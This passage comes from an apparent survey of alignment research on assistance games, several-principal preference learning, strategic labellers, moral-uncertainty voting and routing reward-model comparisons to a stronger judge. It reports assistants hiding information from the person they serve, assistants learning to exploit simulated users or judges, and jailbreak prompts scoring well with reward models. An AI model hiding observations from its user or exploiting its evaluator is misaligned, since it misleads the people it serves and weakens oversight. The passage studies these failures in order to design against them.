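Milli and colleagues found that this pattern holds generally. A robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something people care about. If the model instead includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more and still does better than one that obeys blindly. They therefore recommend erring toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple.

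They also suggest a test for features missing from the robot's model. A robot that has heard only one order should nearly always infer a preference that agrees with that order. If it would disobey the first order, its model probably can't represent the reason for the order, and the robot should become more obedient.

People may also still be learning what they like. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a person who chooses repeatedly between options whose rewards she is still learning. Assistance improved results for most of the simulated learners. But when the robot assumed that the person already knew which option was best and made only random mistakes, the results could be worse than with no help.

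*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) avoids estimating a reward because small errors in the estimate can lead to serious harm. Its assistant instead tries to increase a person's *empowerment*, the influence that their actions have on what happens next. This resembles attainable utility preservation, applied to the person's abilities rather than the assistant's own. The assistant doesn't need to guess the person's goal, but it also has no reason to favor the abilities they care about.

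### When the assistant hides information

Even an assistant that fully shares a person's goal may do better by showing her less. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) studied games in which neither player sees everything. They define an action as interfering with the person's observations if another action would have had the same effects and reward but given her more information. They found three reasons for an assistant to interfere.

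First, the assistant may know something that it can't say. If it knows that a program's tests are broken but can't send a message, it could hide the test results as a warning. This works only if the user knows what the missing results mean, because otherwise she loses information. Emmons and colleagues prove that such actions are sometimes necessary even when the human acts perfectly. They also prove that at least one optimal policy doesn't interfere with her observations when the policy is judged as a whole, since its signals can tell her more than the hidden observations would have.

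Second, hiding information from a person can help an assistant learn what she values. Suppose Alice is choosing between two hotels, and the assistant will book ten more trips for her. The first hotel is quiet and has a view, while the second has only a view. If she sees all of these features, she picks the first, and the assistant learns nothing about which feature she values. If it hides the first hotel's view, she must choose between quiet and a view, and her choice reveals which she prefers. The assistant no longer has this reason to hide information if Alice can tell it what she wants, or if she plays optimally instead of thinking only about the immediate choice.

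The third reason is that Alice makes mistakes. Suppose plan A is better than plan B by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and Alice picks the better plan with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$ when she sees a difference of $d$. If she sees the real difference, she picks A 73% of the time when it is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an average gain of 3.86 points. If she sees only the average difference of 4, she picks A 98% of the time, for an average gain of 3.93. The assistant therefore does slightly better by hiding the real difference.

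Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. In practice, people rarely know an assistant's policy, and a supervisor can't easily tell helpful hiding from concealment. In the researchers' experiment, interference also destroyed useful information, and the assistant had more reason to interfere when it had more private information. A designer should therefore give the person and the assistant a good way to send each other messages and then forbid interference, even if this occasionally loses a little reward.

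### How a bad human model shows

The most direct check is how well the model predicts the behavior of people who weren't in its training data. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of Minecraft players, using recordings of 18 games played by five people. The table shows four of these models, and lower prediction error is better.

| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes alone |
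|---|---|---|
| Trained for reward with PPO | 12.2 | 99% |
| Trained for reward with AlphaZero | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates recorded players | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates players and plans ahead | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two models trained only for reward built much faster than people do, and the assistants trained with them did worst when paired with other human models. The imitator predicted single actions best but fell far behind real players over ten minutes, because small errors added up. A designer should therefore check a human model's predictions of both single actions and whole tasks. The researchers used the model in the fourth row for their final assistant.

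Testing an assistant only with the human model it trained on hides this problem. The designer should also test it with other human models and then with real people, and compare the results with those of people working alone. If the assistant performs much worse with real people than with simulated ones, this suggests that it has learned to exploit patterns specific to the simulation.

During use, the clearest sign that the assistant's model of a person is wrong is that she keeps correcting the same thing. Another is that the assistant grows more certain of her goal without getting better at predicting her next action. Both can also happen when she changes her mind, so the assistant should become less certain and ask her what she wants, instead of fitting her new behaviour to the old goal.

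### Assistance games for language models

AssistanceZero's networks were small and never handled language, but Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train a language model in the same way. The actions would be messages in a conversation, and the hidden goal would be a written task description. A second language model would play the user, and a third would judge at the end whether the task was complete. For programming, the hidden goal could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass.

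They expect such an assistant to ask more questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation instead of a single reply. They also expect less deception, because fooling the simulated user wouldn't fool a judge that is given the real task. This is plausible, but the judge's score would be another proxy reward, and a strong assistant could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Hidden tests have the same weakness if they leave out something the user wants.

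Deng and colleagues have already tried parts of this plan. They trained a clarifier, which learned to ask a simulated customer about a hidden goal. But they didn't train the agent that did the work to share the customer's reward, so the experiment didn't test whether a language model would learn to divide the work with a person or hold back when unsure.

The simulated user would probably be the hardest part to get right. A language model playing a customer may be more patient and clearer about its goal than a real customer. An assistant trained with it could read too much into a real customer's careless phrase, as the block-building robot did with a block that a person placed at the side by chance.

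## Serving several people and consulting other AI systems

In an assistance game with one human, the human has no reason to mislead the robot, because both want the same thing. But when a robot serves several people, each may be able to pull it towards their own goal by exaggerating their preferences. People also have limited time to answer the robot's questions. Another AI system can save them time by answering some of these questions, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward model it is supposed to correct.

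### Several people with different goals

In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the assistance game to N people, each with a private reward function $R_i$. In the version they analyse, everyone first does some work, which shows the robot what they like. The robot then picks the course of action τ with the highest total reward, $\sum_i R_i(\tau)$. A designer could instead have the robot maximise the lowest individual reward.

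Suppose Alice likes a room at 18 °C and Bob likes it at 22 °C. Each sets the thermostat for a day, and the robot then keeps it at the average, 20 °C. If Bob knows Alice will set it to 18 °C, he can set it to 26 °C, and the average becomes the 22 °C he wanted.

Common forms of inverse reinforcement learning have the same weakness, because they match the average features of all the demonstrations. To get average features $\phi^*$, a strategic person gives a demonstration with features as close as possible to

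$$N\phi^* - \sum_{j \ne i}\phi(\tau_j).$$

Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can find this demonstration quickly, so designers can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

Changing the rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard proved that if people's preferences can take any form, the only rules under which nobody ever gains by misreporting their preferences are those that let a single person choose, those that consider only two outcomes, and random mixtures of such rules.

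Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist comments by sending it a great many messages that were far more extreme than normal conversation.

### Making exaggeration costly

The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose is to learn from work whose results people have to live with. They call such an arrangement *collegial*. Person i then maximises

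$$\beta\,R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\big],$$

where β is the importance of her own demonstration relative to the robot's later action.

If Bob loses the square of the difference between the actual temperature and 22 °C, and exaggerates by x degrees, his payoff is $-\beta x^2 - (2 - x/2)^2$. His best choice is x = 4/(4β + 1). He sets the thermostat to 26 °C at β = 0, 22.8 °C at β = 1 and about 22.1 °C at β = 10. He never becomes completely honest, because the penalty for a tiny exaggeration is almost zero.

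When the options are separate, a large enough β can make everyone honest. Suppose people face a single choice with rewards between 0 and M, and each person's favourite option beats every other by at least γ. A person who gives a dishonest demonstration loses at least βγ and gains at most M, so everyone is honest if β exceeds M/γ. The required β can be large. In the researchers' gridworld, the strategic person became honest only when β was above 100.

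A smaller β still reduces the incentive to lie. Suppose a voter values three options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and two other voters back her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which is worth 1/3 to her on average if it is settled at random. She does better by voting for her second choice, which then wins and is worth 0.4. If she also receives whatever she votes for (β = 1), honesty is worth 0.83 and switching only 0.8. Over all possible values that add up to 1, the share of voters who could ever gain by lying falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

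This works for people who share a room or a workshop. It helps much less with language models, because someone paid to compare a chatbot's answers isn't affected by the one she picks. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender.

### When averaging and voting disagree

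Honest demonstrations still leave out a lot. Suppose three flatmates share a robot that has time for one chore each evening.

| Chore | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Value to Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Cleaning | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Gardening | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Two of the three flatmates vote for cooking, but cleaning has the highest total points even though it is nobody's first choice. A robot that watches each flatmate do their favourite chore never sees anyone clean. If it chooses cooking, it loses 0.2 points every evening compared with cleaning. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) proved that this difficulty is specific to groups. A robot serving one person who always picks her best option can copy her and lose nothing, but with several people the loss can keep growing for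 as long as the robot runs.

The proposed solution lets people choose in turn and carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before, so each person has a reason to reveal a full ranking. The guarantee is weak because a ranking doesn't show how much more someone likes one chore than another. With M options, the best possible total can be about √(M log M) times what the robot achieves, ignoring constants.

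Totals depend on the scale of each person's values. If Ana multiplies all her values by ten, her preferences stay the same, but cooking now has the highest total. The caring coefficients of considerate agents raised the same problem.

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) studied this problem for an agent that is unsure which ethical theory is right. Their main examples are utilitarianism, in which an action's rightness depends on everyone's well-being, and deontology, in which it depends on rules about what one may do. The agent gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct. It could weight each theory's reward by its credence and add them up, but nobody knows how many units of well-being equal one broken rule. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore tested two ways to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the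 scale of its rewards.

In *variance voting*, the agent picks the action a with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a) - \mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward that the theory assigns to what follows from action $a$ in state $s$. The average of $Q_i$ over the available actions is $\mu_i(s)$, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of $Q_i$ over those actions, averaged over the states the agent visits.

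In *Nash voting*, each theory has a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. A separate learning algorithm for each theory allocates its votes to get the best result for that theory, and the agent takes the action with the most votes, weighted by credence in each theory.

The flatmates can take the place of the theories, with equal credence in each.

| Rule | Chore chosen | If Ana multiplies her values by ten |
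|---|---|---|
| Highest total | cleaning | cooking |
| Vote for first choices | cooking | cooking |
| Nash voting | cooking | cooking |
| Variance voting | cleaning | cleaning |

Variance voting does best here because its result doesn't depend on the units Ana uses, and it still selects the compromise. In Nash voting, Ana and Ben put all their votes on cooking and outvote Chloe.

### How the voting schemes fail

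Ecoffet and Lehman ran their tests on small grids based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it onto a track with one person. With Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence always won a single decision, however large X was. When two such decisions shared one budget, votes were sometimes saved for the second, so the stakes began to matter. Nash voting also did not choose a compromise option that was neither theory's favourite. Variance voting responded to the stakes and chose the compromise when the credences were fairly close.

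But an option that no theory favours can change the result of variance voting. Suppose the trolley is heading for ten people. Utilitarianism scores diverting it at −1 and doing nothing at −10, while deontology scores them at −1 and 0. When there is only one decision, with two options, normalising makes both theories' preferences equally strong, so the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 50%.

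Adding a button that causes a much larger disaster, which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10, changes when the agent diverts the trolley, even though neither theory would press the button. The standard deviation of the utilitarian scores rises from 4.5 to 139, so the normalized utilitarian scores for diverting and doing nothing become almost equal. The deontological standard deviation rises only from 0.5 to 4.5. The agent now diverts the trolley only if its credence in utilitarianism exceeds 77%. In the experiments, Nash voting was immune to this effect.

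No deterministic voting rule avoids every such flaw. Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must be a dictatorship. Variance voting seems the better choice when the designer fixes the list of options, but a poor one when others can add to it. It also requires true scores. A designer can compute an ethical theory's scores directly, but has to rely on people to report their own.

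### Uncertainty about one reward and conflict between several

Whether a robot should ask a question also depends on whether it is missing data or facing real disagreement. Suppose one house has a single occupant, who is equally likely to want a cool room or a warm one, and another has two occupants, one who wants a cool room and one who wants a warm one. Each person values their preferred temperature at 1, the opposite one at 0, and a medium setting at 0.6.

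| What the robot does | One person, preference unknown | Two people, average value |
|---|---|---|
| Picks cool or warm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Picks medium | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Asks, then acts | 1, minus the cost of asking | 0.6, minus the cost of asking |

The first two rows are identical, so an agent that considers only expected reward can't tell the houses apart. But a question is worth up to 0.4 in the first house and nothing in the second, where the robot instead needs a fair rule or a separate heater for each room. A chatbot can often do the equivalent by asking each user what they need and answering accordingly.

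Ordinary reward modelling removes the information needed to make this distinction. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability that people prefer a response to the alternatives. In their example, most users of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students.

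Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from reading about the grant and the other 20%, the poorer students, gain 20 points. The information is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points on average, but the reward model learns to score responses that include it below those that omit it. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, the average would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover the average from comparisons alone in every case.

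Their alternative trains a reward model to output a range of scores for each response, which is meant to represent differences in people's circumstances and goals. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish the two. In one version of the method, the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A designer who sees a drop like this can tell that the data mix conflicting goals.

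The researchers then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. A standard reward model gave the harmful answer a higher score for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to make a chatbot break its rules. The best version of their method cut this to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

Pessimism suits this case because a harmful answer should lose even if it is helpful. In the Pell Grant case, the same rule would leave the information out because of the 80% who lose a point. The designer has to decide whether one side's objection should count as a veto, and can't determine that from the spread of the scores.

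### When labellers misreport

Pooling also gives labellers a reason to lie. When the three flatmates compare chores honestly, cooking wins 67% of its comparisons and cleaning wins 50%. If Chloe pretends to prefer cleaning to gardening, cleaning ties with cooking at 67%, which gives her a chance of avoiding cooking, the chore she values least.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can make the trained policy almost worthless by overstating her view on a feature that matters to nobody. This can happen even under a method designed for people with different preferences. But with k labellers, a method that removes every incentive to lie achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, for much the same reason as in Gibbard's theorem.

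Their compromise uses a median. If three people want 18, 21 and 22 °C, the one who wants 22 can get it from a robot that averages the requests by claiming to want 27. A robot that takes the median will choose 21, however far above 21 that person's claim is. The full method estimates each labeller's reward weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each weight. It then picks the policy whose worst-case reward within those margins is highest. The most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve it.

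The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the policy can vary those features independently. It also relies on the median being close to the average. In the Pell Grant example, the median is −1 and the average is 3.2, so a median rule would fail the poorer students just as the Borda count does. These results are all theoretical and don't show how often paid labellers misreport.

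### A reward function that looks for exploits

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a more active role for a second AI system. Normally, the agent searches for flaws in a reward function that can't respond. If the reward function were an agent too, it could search for situations that the first agent rates highly and people rate badly, so that designers could correct these errors. They noted that this reward agent would have to be more powerful than the agent it checks, but didn't specify in what sense.

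Searching can find flaws that random checks miss. If one response in 10,000 contains an exploit, a random sample of 1,000 responses has about a 10% chance of including one. If a reward agent can search for candidates, and one in 100 of those it finds is an exploit, 1,000 candidates will almost certainly include at least one.

Choosing what to reward this second agent for is difficult. If it earns a point whenever a person's label contradicts the reward model, it will also learn to find responses that people misjudge. Several people should therefore check each case before it changes the reward model.

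### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger model

A simpler arrangement uses a second model only when the first is unsure. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, combined a small, fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that reasons at length before it answers. The procedure has four steps:

1. The small model, with 8 billion parameters, reads a prompt and two responses. It estimates the difference in reward and its own uncertainty u, which it calculates much as a Bayesian last layer does.
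2. If u is below a threshold, training uses the small model's estimate.
3. Otherwise DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and names a winner or declares a tie.
4. Training reinforces each response according to its average lead over the other responses to the same prompt.

Xu and colleagues chose a measure of missing data because they expect a judge to help little where people really differ.

They tested the router on RM-Bench, which has 11,943 comparisons designed to expose reward models that prefer style to substance.

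| Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain cases sent | Accuracy, random cases sent | Time, uncertain cases sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 9 minutes |
| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 19 minutes |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 37 minutes |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 50 minutes |
| 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94 minutes |

Sending the judge 44% of the cases achieved 69% of the possible improvement in 53% of the time. The judge took longer over uncertain cases than over random ones, which suggests they really were harder. Using the judge also helped on subjects that the small model's 6,766 training pairs had covered poorly. At the same setting, accuracy rose from 60% to 84% on mathematics and from 54% to 78% on code, but only from 67% to 73% on chat.

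The benefit to a trained policy was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the policy trained without the judge scored 28.1%. Sending 18% of comparisons to the judge raised the score to 29.8%, while sending a similar number chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. Other language models graded these tests.

The saving still matters because training needed about 117,000 comparisons. At the 200 requests per minute available for the benchmark tests, the judge would take nearly ten hours to handle them all and less than two hours to handle 18% of them.

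### What the router misses

The judge can correct only the mistakes that the router sends to it. Suppose the small model gets 200 of 1,000 comparisons wrong, and the router sends 300 comparisons to the judge, including 120 of the mistakes. Even a perfect judge would leave the other 80 mistakes, for an accuracy of 92%. If the judge learned from similar data and repeats half of the mistakes it receives, accuracy falls to 86%, before counting any new mistakes of its own. Training against these scores then makes the remaining mistakes more common.

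This is a realistic worry, given how often frontier models from different companies make the same mistakes. The problem may also appear in the safety category of RewardBench, another test that Xu and colleagues used. Sending the most uncertain 42.5% of cases raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while sending random ones raised it to 91.6%. The small model may have been confidently wrong about some unsafe answers. The difference is small, though, and the uncertainty router did slightly better on RM-Bench's safety questions.

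The method also treats the judge's verdict as almost certain. If the designer sets that certainty at 99%, a verdict counts as a lead of 4.6 points, while a small model that is 80% sure of its choice gives a lead of only 1.4. A shared mistake therefore does more harm once the judge has confirmed it.

The judge could pass doubtful cases to human labellers, as Xu and colleagues suggest for the most uncertain comparisons. This requires the judge to recognise which cases it is likely to get wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this ability as a key property of an AI judge and warns that language models are unreliable at reporting their own uncertainty.

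A designer should therefore also have people check a random sample of the cases that the router marks as safe. In the example above, a random sample of 100 of the 700 comparisons that never reached the judge would contain about 11 mistakes, enough to show that the small model is overconfident.
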